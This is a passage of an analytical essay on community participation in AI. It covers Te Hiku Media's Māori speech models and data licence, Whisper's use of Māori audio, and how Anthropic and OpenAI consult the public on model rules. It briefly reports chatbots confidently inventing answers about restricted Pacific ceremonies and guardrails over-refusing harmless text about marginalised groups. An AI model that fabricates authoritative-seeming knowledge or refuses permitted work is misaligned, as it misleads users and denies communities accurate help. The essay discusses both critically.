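Te Hiku measured the error rate on recordings it had chosen, and it had good reason not to rely on the standard test. FLEURS is a widely used speech benchmark covering about a hundred languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) assessed it as they would mark a student's work. Its Māori sentences are translations of Wikipedia text. Only four instances mention Māori people, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. One sentence describes heavy traffic as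 "taumaha", a word for something physically or emotionally heavy. There seem to be only four speakers, and two of them pronounce Māori poorly. Because of these problems with wording and pronunciation, a model could score better on FLEURS by getting better at recognising bad Māori.

Te Hiku's own benchmark, Te Taumata, starts with four native speakers born before 1930, who mostly grew up without English at home. It also includes younger speakers and people who switch between Māori and English in the same conversation. The station therefore defines what counts as good speech recognition more fully than any other community in these projects. However, Te Taumata scores can't be compared directly with FLEURS scores.

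### A model held back over one sound

One version of the model kept dropping text when the speaker changed, so the team trained another. The new version handled speaker changes better and had a lower error rate, and most developers would have released it. But Te Hiku's language specialists also read the transcripts and noticed that the new version no longer recognized an important feature of the region's speech.

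In Te Taitokerau, the northern region that includes the Far North, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". They say "hakarongo" (to listen) but write "whakarongo". Earlier versions of the model had spelled such words correctly, but the new version turned "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which makes no sense. It also confused "ko" with "kua", two words that can begin a sentence. The specialists could tolerate this error because either word would be grammatical, but they would not accept the "wh" errors, and Te Hiku held the model back.

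The word error rate could not have settled this, because it counts "haka mua" for "whakamua" as one wrong word and one extra word, like any other two errors, although the spelling misrepresents how the model's community speaks. The engineers suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, in which an "h" sound is normally written "h". They added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, with a lot of regional variation, and over 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech. The spelling then improved enough for release, and the error rate fell further.

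Few of the other projects can show such a direct link between what a community knows and what a model does. In the Uli dataset, an annotator who alone recognised a local Tamil slur could be outvoted, whereas at Te Hiku the two or three people who knew the dialect could stop a release. Their task was easier in one respect, since judgements about gendered abuse often can't be marked right or wrong as a spelling can.

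The specialists also wrote the annotation guideline for transcribers, which covers spelling, numbers and how to look up unknown words. One person transcribes each recording and a senior expert reviews it. If the audio is hard to make out, the two discuss it and agree on a label.

### Guardianship instead of ownership

Te Hiku regards itself as the kaitiaki of the recordings, not their owner. Kaitiaki is close in meaning to guardian or custodian, and kaitiakitanga is the practice of guardianship. Unlike an owner, who may sell a thing or give it away, a guardian has duties to the people it came from, including ancestors and descendants not yet born, and must decide how it is used in line with tikanga, Māori customs and protocols.

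The Kaitiakitanga licence requires any benefit from the data to flow back to its source. Te Hiku does not release the data openly but considers requests under tikanga. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the version for Te Hiku Media's online transcription tool, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve its models. Nobody may use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Other software can access the models through the Papa Reo API, which has stricter terms. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, Kukutai (2024) lists surveillance, tracking and mining Māori data among the banned uses and says that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement.

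The licence also contains an argument against open release. Most Indigenous people lack the money and computers to do much with a free dataset, while a large company can build a product from it within weeks and sell them access, so formally equal access would widen the gap. The weakness is that the same ban applies to small Māori groups, which now have to ask Te Hiku if they want to train their own models. Te Hiku also calls the licence a work in progress that "will evolve as we see fit", which gives users little certainty about next year's terms.

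This is a practical form of data sovereignty. The term usually means handling data according to the law of the country where it is located. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes the Māori version as holding anyone who uses Māori data to the standards and laws of the Māori people instead of those of the colonial government. The best-known international statement of the idea is the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They complement the older FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not require that its subjects benefit from it or have any say in its use.

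Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* reports that Te Hiku Media turned down several companies that wanted its data. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, argued that Māori should decide whether Siri speaks Māori. *Power to the People?* (2022), which treats Te Hiku as a case study in participatory AI, describes Te Hiku as wanting more than payment. Its position is that projects using Māori data should directly benefit Māori and that Māori should carry them out.

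The concern was still current in November 2026, when *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reported on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig. Craig treats data as a living taonga (treasure) and warned that when Māori hand their data to companies that don't care about them, its value leaves the community.

### What a licence cannot stop

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's permission to train Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022. Chandran (2023), in Radio New Zealand's version of the Thomson Reuters Foundation article, reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. The Māori audio was only 0.2% of the total but more than three times the amount used to train Te Hiku's first model.

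Te Hiku responded in Papa Reo's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). Willison (2023), a software developer, linked to the post and quoted its central question, which includes "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data". New Zealand law provides little support for such a challenge. Kukutai explains that Indigenous peoples lack enforceable intellectual property rights over collectively held knowledge, that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law, and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She suggests that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence.

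Even a willing developer would find it hard to undo the training. On a Whisper download page, a user asked for a new version trained without Māori. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell proposed first working with Māori to clarify how others may use their data, then retraining and re-releasing the models. The first reply pointed out that the request was on the page of an English-only version. Retraining the multilingual versions would be expensive and would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

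The recordings are safest if outsiders never get them. Mahelona's slides advise other language communities not to store data on "free" platforms such as YouTube or Facebook. One reason, according to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, is that people who upload material to Google's services allow the company to make derivative works from it, which may include training its models. Te Hiku built its own streaming and archive platforms partly for this reason. The licence sets terms for people Te Hiku has chosen to deal with, and it might help in a dispute with one of them. But it gives Te Hiku no way to detect a customer who saves thousands of transcripts to train a rival model.

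### Money, chips and other people's models

Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch ‘Rongo’ To Support The Correct Pronunciation*, a press release about the station's pronunciation app, mentions that the government awarded $13 million in 2019 to Papa Reo, a seven-year project to build language tools for te reo and then other languages. Mahelona puts total funding at $15 million by 2022, a sum few language communities could raise. The station controls its recordings, but most of the money comes from a state that suppressed the language for decades. The seven-year award runs out about now.

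*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that researchers made with less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually expect to need hundreds. It runs offline on an ordinary machine. In Papua New Guinea, the speakers of Hula, who number about 10,000, run a platform where volunteers translate sentences and record their voices, and elders review the results. *Vavanagi* (2026) presents the platform as the first language technology project for a language of that size in which the community started, designed, built and governs everything. So far the platform is collecting material that the community or others could later use to build translation and speech recognition.

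Te Hiku's speech model is also small, with 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) compared with 1,550 million for the large version of Whisper. The station still depends on outside companies. It first used Mozilla's software, then moved to Nvidia's, and it trains on Nvidia's chips. This dependence is fairly mild, because Te Hiku changed suppliers without giving either of them its recordings and could presumably do so again.

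A community that wanted its own chatbot would find it hard to avoid depending on an existing base model. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a report from the University of Waikato, tested whether Māori could have language models of their own. It notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips priced at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The chips alone would cost between $400 million and $480 million. The Waikato researchers instead adapted existing models on local computers, and inherited their faults. One model, which its developers had trained only on English, could not handle the macron, the line that marks a long vowel, and wrote "tngata" for "tāngata" (people). Llama 2 understood some Māori but always answered in English until the researchers trained it further. One of its later answers ended with the same word repeated over and over.

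Better models than those now exist, but a community that fine-tunes somebody else's model still starts from text it did not choose, including any Māori text the developer scraped. Storage is easier to bring under local control. Mathieson (2026), in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*, reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of a group of tribal leaders concerned with data, is setting up a decentralised network where Māori organisations can keep their data independently of government sites. The network does not address who makes the chips.

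### Who within a people decides

"The community" at Te Hiku means five tribes, their trustees, the elders and a small staff. Nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous when Leoni and colleagues wrote. The line of authority is short and clear for the dialect of the Far North. It is less clear for the campaign recordings, because speakers all over the country, including volunteers from other tribes, gave them to an organisation that answers to the Far North.

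Te Hiku partly avoids the problem by leaving authority with whoever supplied the data. Its app for tribal radio stations lets each station control its own content, and the transcription tool leaves guardianship with the uploader. But "Māori data" can belong to several overlapping groups. Many people regard the hapū, or clan, as the main social unit, while most discussion of data sovereignty concerns the larger iwi. *Intersecting Whakapapa* (Smith and Paranihi-Anae, 2025) discusses families who are both Māori and Pacific, and whose data may therefore concern two peoples with different customs.

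Taiuru's *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* raises a Māori objection to the whole enterprise, arguing that voice recognition of te reo is colonisation and commercialisation whether Māori or outsiders do it. He writes that traditional stories warn against recording the voice, and he believes this is why learned elders avoided it. If he is right, better governance cannot repair the wrong. Te Hiku can reply that its own elders set the direction and lent their voices, and that the language is a living treasure that should not sit in a museum. Neither side can settle this for all Māori, so a developer looking for one Māori view to follow would have to pick a side.

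Taiuru also criticises Māori who coined terms for phones and printers but did not share them, so the words never came into general use. The same objection could apply to a restrictive licence, since a language needs to circulate to survive and a guardian can restrict it too much.

### Knowledge that a model should not have

*Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, August 2026) reports a new partnership that aims to make tikanga central to artificial intelligence. At Te Hiku, tikanga mostly governs what people do with the data and the model. In a system that answers questions, tikanga would also have to govern the answers, including when the system should not answer.

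Remedies for hermeneutical injustice usually involve spreading a concept, such as teaching the public the term "sexual harassment" or teaching a moderation model why an insult about idols hurts. These remedies assume that the group wants outsiders to understand, which is not always true. Kukutai explains that many Māori consider whakapapa, the knowledge of genealogy that also ties people to ancestral mountains, rivers and species, to be tapu (sacred). A chatbot's inability to recite a family's whakapapa does not wrong the family, because the relatives have the knowledge and can use it among themselves, much as Alice Walker's parents kept their view of white people within the family. Adding whakapapa to a training set, the normal answer when a group is missing from the data, would create an injustice by taking the decision about sharing away from the only people entitled to make it, and could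 expose the knowledge to appropriation.

Leaving restricted knowledge out of the training data isn't enough, because a language model will usually answer questions about it anyway. Kevyn Wahuzue, founder of Kanaky Tech and creator of Pasifika AI, a system for Pacific languages, cultures and histories, makes this point in *Building Artificial Intelligence that knows its limits* (2026), an interview with the Pacific news service PINA. He says mainstream systems "cannot tell you how much they know, and they do not stop." They write as confidently about topics on which they have no material as about well-documented ones, and much Pacific knowledge is missing because people deliberately did not publish it. Someone who asks about a restricted ceremony may therefore get an invented one. The real ceremony remains secret, but outsiders now have a false version that looks authoritative, and the people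 who know better cannot correct it without revealing the true one.

Wahuzue wants users to see how to trace an answer to its source, and the limits of the system's information, before they quote it. PINA summarised his wider position in a headline as "designing for refusal". A system designed this way has to distinguish missing material from restricted material. If nobody has digitised a word list, it can report that it lacks a source, and someone may supply one. If a clan restricts a story, the system should not search for it and should refer the user to the people with authority over it. The refusal also needs careful wording, because "I may not tell you about that ceremony" confirms that restricted knowledge exists.

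*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that when people refuse to share knowledge in order to protect it, they may also keep it from their own people and stop its transmission. A public chatbot cannot distinguish a grandchild in Auckland who has a right to an answer from a tourist who types the same question but does not. Sharing knowledge through relationships works better. The Māori company Āhau, for example, offers an app in which families record their whakapapa in encrypted databases that they manage themselves, and the company keeps no copy.

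A cautious developer might also make its model refuse too much. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited already blocked many harmless sentences about marginalised groups, and "respect for Indigenous knowledge" could become a reason to avoid Pacific topics altogether. A refusal respects a community only if the community chose it, or the developer at least asked the community. In another PINA headline, Wahuzue warns that AI cannot speak for Pacific communities without a mandate. The Pacific has hundreds of peoples, so the same requirement applies to Pasifika AI when it decides what to withhold on their behalf.

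### If most speakers use a commercial model

Commercial models have become good at Māori, which the Waikato report treats as a loss of sovereignty over the language. A teenager who wants homework help may see only a useful tool. Members of the three communities in the Collective Intelligence Project's trial made little use of even the chatbots they had helped to write, so loyalty alone will probably not keep people using a Māori system.

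This hardly matters for Te Hiku's original purpose of transcribing its archive, which the station can do even if every listener also uses ChatGPT. It matters more for the wider aim of restoring the language. Duncan and colleagues count about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, and second-language learners are among the people most likely to use such technology. Learners are also the least able to notice when a chatbot puts Māori words into an English sentence structure. If they copy its mistakes and post them online, the next model may train on them.

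The strongest practical argument for Te Hiku sharing its carefully checked recordings is that commercial models otherwise learn from worse material, such as the Māori portion of a well-known web corpus, which the Waikato researchers found to be poor and often mislabelled. Sharing might improve the Māori that most people hear, but the station would give up its main bargaining power, and no licence could reliably get the data back. Which risk is greater depends on how much the companies' models would improve, which nobody outside the companies can easily measure.

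Te Hiku can use its benchmark to gain a little influence without supplying any training data, by testing a commercial model and publishing only the scores. This is simple with Whisper, which anyone can download and run locally. But to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, Te Hiku would have to send that company recordings of its elders.

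## The charge of tokenism: input without power

Te Hiku's language specialists could hold back a speech model because Te Hiku owned it. Nobody who joined a STELA focus group or voted on Anthropic's public constitution had that kind of power, and critics of participatory AI think this matters more than the quality of what the participants wrote. Their argument is roughly that marginalised groups suffer epistemic injustice in AI largely because other people decide which concepts a model will use, so a remedy has to change who decides. In their view, consultation isn't a remedy because it collects opinions but leaves the decision with the same people. They add that it may do harm, because the public will more readily accept a decision if it believes the people affected had a say.

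The charge of tokenism depends on a doubtful claim, that a remedy has to change who decides. A judge who believes a witness and still rules against her has not done her a testimonial injustice. Similarly, a developer who listens carefully, adopts a community's concepts where they fit and explains any refusal may have repaired some of the injustice. Contributory injustice is harder to repair this way, because a community that can only advise has only the developer's goodwill to protect it against a refusal to use its concepts.

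### From Arnstein's ladder to participation-washing

Planners argued about tokenism in the 1960s. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on residents' participation in programmes to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, sorted such arrangements into eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or cure them of their complaints. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. On these rungs, officials tell residents about a plan, ask for their views in a survey or a meeting, or give a few of them seats on a board where others can outvote them. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

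Beltoft and colleagues place most public input to a "living" AI constitution on the tokenism rungs, including the input their own Danish scheme would collect. They don't consider such input illegitimate, but they want organisers to say which rung they are offering. They admit that a committee could ignore everything citizens tell it. They call this participation washing, find it "hard to prevent by design", and can only urge developers to take contributions seriously.

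Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data already participate as workers, often without recognition. A designer who asks users for their opinions at one stage of a project is consulting them. Participation as justice takes much longer because it depends on lasting relationships in which participants share power. A company can easily pay for a month of consultation and then describe it as justice.

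*Power to the People?*, the 2022 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that includes Te Hiku as a case study, distinguishes projects by their aims. Some ask for people's input to improve an algorithm's performance, while others let a group explore what it needs, which may not be an algorithm. Birhane and colleagues warn that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, and they recommend asking who mainly benefits from it. Three of them later helped to write STELA, which produced a list of rules but no model trained on it, so being aware of the danger evidently does not remove it.

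Suresh and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on participation and foundation models, attribute much of the difficulty to the models being general-purpose. Patients and nurses can say a lot about a tool for their own clinic because they know who will use it and what could go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consult everyone about every possible use, so the questions become vague and each person has very little influence. Suresh and colleagues therefore propose a layer between the general model and the finished product, where people from one field, such as journalism or clinical care, would agree on norms, data and governance that many applications could share.

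Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, argue that goals such as "helpful, honest, and harmless" avoid objections because they are so abstract. Their examples of success are narrower, such as a food donation service whose stakeholders helped researchers design a model that allocated donations better than the service had in the past. They also point out that ChatGPT's users are not a community, since they share no identity or norms. This makes the critics' demand for power harder to meet, because a company that wanted to hand over control of a general chatbot would first have to decide which group should get it.

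### How Anthropic and OpenAI write their rules

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for the model. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing. The author list also includes Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, followed by "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

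Anthropic says it asked various external experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. It expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions, and hopes an outside community will arise to criticise such documents. Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen external reviewers named in the acknowledgements are Catholic clergy: a pastor in Los Altos and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. The announcement mentions no public vote, although Anthropic had run one in 2023. The named authors include Claude models but no community organisation.

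Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a first round of talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from various departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and that August it reported a full experiment in *Collective alignment* (2025).

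About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third of them lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other countries. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Where its rankings differed most from the participants', a researcher or another AI system drafted a possible change to the text, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided whether to adopt it.

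On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI reads this as broad support for the Spec, but the model had also learned from data on human preferences, so participants may partly have been agreeing with those preferences. The average could also hide a minority. It would still be about 80% if one participant in twenty always disagreed with the model and the rest agreed 84% of the time.

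OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the experiment, reproduces one of the changes OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content written for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party. OpenAI calls this kind of edit a clarification because the existing principles already supported what participants wanted.

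OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because this could enable individualised political targeting on a huge scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and adds that the provider keeps final authority.

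OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the drafted changes matched what they meant, and that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate. It also warned that the more authority a rule had over the model's other instructions, the less likely public input was to change it.

In January 2026, OpenAI published the participants' own criteria for good answers as a dataset, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, present as the views of the people surveyed and not of the company. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add others. Nobody else rated the criteria they added. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

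r × n^(1/4)

to the answer's score, where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rated a ready-made criterion, it counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one that a participant wrote, since the fourth root of 16 is 2 and the fourth root of 1 is 1. A person who brings a concept that the researchers had not thought of therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if everyone else would have liked it. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

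Neither company describes giving any community a binding vote or a veto. Both practise what Arnstein calls consultation, and the constitution's reviewers and the survey's participants had no recourse if the company ignored them. In a post on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that the choice of values "requires societal deliberation and collective input". Lawfare treats it as an open question which outsiders will have a role in shaping Claude's constitution.

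### Who speaks for a community

A company that offered a veto would have to give it to particular people. This creates a risk of elite capture, in which the better-placed members of a group steer its resources or politics towards their own interests. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò examines this problem in the essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and the book *Elite Capture* (2022).

Táíwò accepts that people who live with oppression often know things about it that others miss. He objects to well-meaning organisations applying this idea by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Money, schooling, language and immigration rules influence who is present. Deferring to somebody in the room does nothing for the people those barriers keep out, who may well have the knowledge the organisation most needs. It can also unfairly burden the person in the room,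 who has to answer for millions of others.

The companies' consultations have barriers of this kind too. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Anthropic's talks with religious groups drew on scholars and clergy, who usually have institutional backing. In October 2026, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reported on the company's meeting with Swami Sarvapriyananda. He belongs to the Ramakrishna Order, founded by Swami Vivekananda, whom a Mod-Guide contributor quoted on idol worship. He can explain the order's philosophy with authority, but he has no mandate from the Hindus of underprivileged castes in Bangladesh who wrote most of Mod-Guide's Hindu entries. They might disagree with him about what their religion requires.

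An anthropologist makes a similar criticism in *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, warning that the practice can favour some traditions and distort others. The story also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wants ChatGPT to reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Somebody has to choose the weights for that average, and a small group's view will barely change it in any case.

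Kay and colleagues cite an older, bleaker version of this worry from the decolonial scholar Gayatri Spivak, who argued that elites presume to speak for the people they disenfranchise, so that even resistance has to pass through the elite. Táíwò is more hopeful. He recommends building institutions that get results for people who are not in the room when decisions are made, and uses Flint as an example. He writes that the residents needed the lead out of their water, not someone to celebrate or centre their oppression. They worked with scientists who had laboratories to produce test results that officials could not dismiss. An AI equivalent would be a community that can test models and publish the failures whether or not a company consults it, as Te Hiku can with its speech benchmark.

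Even leaders whom a community has properly chosen can wrong some of its members. Political philosophers call this the problem of minorities within minorities, and a case from New Mexico shows why it is hard to solve. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe, and had married a Navajo man. The tribe admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her challenge to the rule, largely out of respect for tribal self-government. The decision left her children without membership, but a ruling in her favour would have let an outside court decide who belonged to the tribe.

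A veto over a chatbot's answers could cause a similar conflict. One CoVal prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under some of the criteria, the answer should use Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. Under others, it should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The short version includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, cited advantages, simple analogies, and some mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. Village elders with a veto might remove the point about gender equality. Without a veto, the criteria come from a crowd that had to read English, which few people in rural Senegal can do. Neither arrangement ensures that second wives are consulted about what the model should say about their lives.

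Choosing representatives by lottery reduces elite capture because it does not favour people with connections, but the sample can still leave out small subgroups. Recording dissent may help more. Beltoft and colleagues point out that if a constitution keeps its minority formulations, anyone can check whether the same constituency loses in every version, which would suggest that others have captured the process. A community could apply the same check to its own guidelines.

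### What people can achieve without a veto

Defenders of consultation can reply that concepts often spread by persuasion, without needing a binding vote. Anthropic's vote added disability to a constitution when the company's own list had not mentioned it. In OpenAI's experiment, a researcher read the participants' reasons and inferred that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

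The history of "sexual harassment" only partly supports this reply. The term spread by persuasion after Carmita Wood's group adopted it in 1975, but employers had much more reason to act on it after 1986, when the Supreme Court ruled that harassment bad enough to create a hostile workplace could be illegal sex discrimination. Input without power can fill a gap in people's understanding, but it is less dependable when the people who need to act would rather not understand.

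Another reply is that a company can make its neglect of proposals visible by publishing its response to each one. US government agencies already have to answer significant public comments on a proposed regulation, and a court can strike the regulation down if they don't. OpenAI did part of this when it explained why it had declined the requests for tailored political content and erotica, and the dataset lets outsiders look for other requests that it passed over.

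However, the company was answering proposals that its own researchers and models had drafted, so no participant could point to a sentence they had written and ask what had happened to it. Participants also have no court to appeal to. A company that answers poorly risks only some bad publicity, and a small community may not be able to generate much.

Companies also have a serious argument for keeping the final say. Participants in OpenAI's survey considered each prompt in isolation, and one persuasive message written for one voter may look harmless. The danger comes from millions of such messages, which participants had no reason to consider. OpenAI, not the participants, would have to answer for that harm.

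This is a good argument for refusing to loosen a safety rule, but it gives a company little reason to overrule Indigenous people in Bangladesh who don't want a model to call them "upojati", since a different word would put nobody in danger. A company could give communities a veto over such matters and keep control of the rest, although it would have to prevent community leaders from using the veto to suppress criticism of themselves. Companies also have reasons other than safety for keeping control. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and Claude's constitution says that Anthropic's more specific guidelines may reflect commercial viability, legal constraints and reputation.

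Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would replace occasional surveys with more continuous public input. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang describes how the government responded in 2024 when AI-generated scam advertisements flooded Taiwanese social media. It texted 200,000 random people to ask what to do. Then 447 people, selected to mirror the population in age, education, region and occupation, deliberated in tables of ten. New laws had unanimous support in parliament within months, and Tang writes that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

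Tang wants AI companies to publish each version of their models' rules and have the models cite the rule behind an answer, so that outsiders can keep checking whether answers follow the rules. Communities would also have their own assistants, which would learn from feedback rewarding answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

The Taiwanese example is impressive, but it worked partly because almost everyone dislikes scams and because a parliament could turn the proposals into law. AI companies answer to no such body on their models' values. Indigenous people make up 2% to 3% of Taiwan's population, so a representative group of 447 would include about a dozen of them, and most tables would have none. An answer that only they found demeaning could still seem reasonable to people on both sides of the country's main political divisions, and group-aware consensus has the same weakness.

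Continuous input corrects a real fault in surveys. Zent and colleagues criticise methods that ask people once and treat their answers as fixed, because people refine their standards as they see more of a model's output. They suggest working with online communities that already debate and revise their own norms, and using material such as a community's written rules instead of consulting its members again. This saves members time but lets researchers interpret a community without asking its members. Zent and colleagues themselves mention the harm done on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum where researchers secretly posted comments written by language models.

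Regular meetings might also give participants some leverage. A survey company can replace a respondent who drops out, and nobody will notice. But if a community organisation has met a developer every month for two years, and the developer has advertised the meetings, the organisation can do some damage to the developer's reputation by leaving and explaining why.

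## The charge of extraction: taking knowledge and labour from communities

An organisation that has met a developer every month for two years has also done two years of work for it. Critics call it extraction when a developer uses what it learns from a community and keeps most of the benefit. For example, OpenAI used Māori recordings to train Whisper, and Te Hiku Media could only object afterwards. Critics who complain of tokenism mean instead that the community's work changes nothing. A company that pays an advisory panel generously but ignores its advice is engaging in tokenism without extraction.

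Avoiding tokenism can make extraction worse. A seat on a governing board gives a community more power than a survey does, but it also takes much more of its members' time. If the company doesn't pay for that time, it extracts more unpaid work from them than a survey would.

### Labour, credit and standing

People who complain of extraction may mean that a developer takes a community's labour, its credit or its standing as a thinker. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) is about the labour, which is exploited when privileged people compel marginalised people to explain their own oppression. This work is usually unpaid, unrecognised and emotionally draining. Berenstain imagines a Black woman, Amina, who tells a white stranger not to touch her hair. A white acquaintance then asks why she was so rude. Amina can explain the long history of white people treating Black women's bodies as objects,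 or she can refuse and risk looking like the stereotype of an angry Black woman. Even if he learns something from her explanation, she has spent time and energy she could have used for something else.

The proposal to consult Māori before retraining Whisper was considerate, but it would have given them the work of explaining their rules after the model had already been trained. If they had declined, their speech would have stayed in the model. Radi, in *Epistemic extortion, between epistemic obligation and political duty*, describes this kind of bind, in which an institution asks a group to help with a project that will affect the group and will go ahead with or without its help, as is the case with most large AI models.

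The complaint about credit is one of epistemic appropriation, which Davis (2018) divides into two harms in *On Epistemic Appropriation*. In epistemic detachment, a marginalised group's concept or argument gains a wider audience, but the audience doesn't learn who produced it. In epistemic misdirection, people use the concept or argument in ways that disproportionately benefit the powerful. One of Davis's examples is "The Enfranchisement of Women", an essay that the *Westminster Review* published in 1851 as the work of John Stuart Mill. Scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor, who married Mill that year, wrote it. Davis does not think Mill meant to exploit her. More likely, the couple doubted that the British public would see any value in a woman's argument for women's rights.

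Anthropic's principle about "microaggressions" did not mention Chester Pierce, who coined the term. This is a mild case of detachment. People don't credit Carmita Wood's group every time they use the term "sexual harassment" either, and a concept that needed a citation with every use would not spread far. It is harder to call the principle misdirection, because the people microaggressions target also benefit if a chatbot commits fewer of them.

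Losing track of a concept's origin matters more if its meaning changes. *Rethinking Epistemic Appropriation* (2021) argues that Davis's definition leaves out cases where wider adoption obscures the concept a community already had. Something like this has happened to "feminicide" in French usage, which has dropped the idea of a crime of the state. If a guideline names the people who supplied a concept, the next developer at least knows whom to ask about it.

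*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) summarises epistemic objectification as treating a knower as a mere source of information and not as someone with their own perspective and reasons. A host can tell from a visitor's wet coat that it is raining without asking the visitor anything. Developers often treat people who rate a chatbot's answers in much the same way. A rater can prefer answer A to answer B, but usually has no way to point out that both rest on the same false assumption about her community.

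Ajmani and colleagues describe an online group that welcomed a member's knowledge only when she did not use it to disagree. Talia Bhatt, an Indian trans woman, belonged to the mostly white group, whose members treated her as an authority on subjects they knew little about. When she objected to an argument that she thought would deny marginalised members a hearing, the moderators disciplined her for being "too heated".

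Quaresmini and colleagues express all these wrongs as a gap:

Δ = |I* − I|

The formula takes the absolute difference between the ideal amount of some good, I*, and the actual amount, I. For exploitation, the good is a fair share of labour. For appropriation it is credit, and for objectification it is recognition of someone's agency. The formula shows that a project can do well on one measure and badly on another. It works less well for labour, because the absolute value hides the direction of the gap. If a fair share is six hours, a community member who works ten has a gap of four, and so does a developer who works two. Quaresmini and colleagues call their approach a deliberate simplification. Somebody would also have to decide what a fair share is, which the two sides often disagree about.

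### Explaining oneself to a gatekeeper

The philosopher David Ludwig has objected that work on epistemic injustice can distract people from material injustice. Powerful people who have to concede something will prefer to offer recognition, because it is easier to give than money. An AI company could likewise praise a community's "lived experience" without changing its model.

Clanchy (2026) replies in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* that being understood matters so much partly because people need it to get other things. Hermeneutical gatekeeping occurs when B controls something A needs and will provide it only if A first makes something about themselves intelligible to B. Carmita Wood told the benefits official only that she had quit for "personal" reasons, and he rejected her claim. New York did not pay unemployment benefits to people who had quit entirely voluntarily, so her income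 depended on whether he understood why she had quit. With a generous universal basic income, she might still have wanted a name for what the professor did, but she would not have needed one to get an income.

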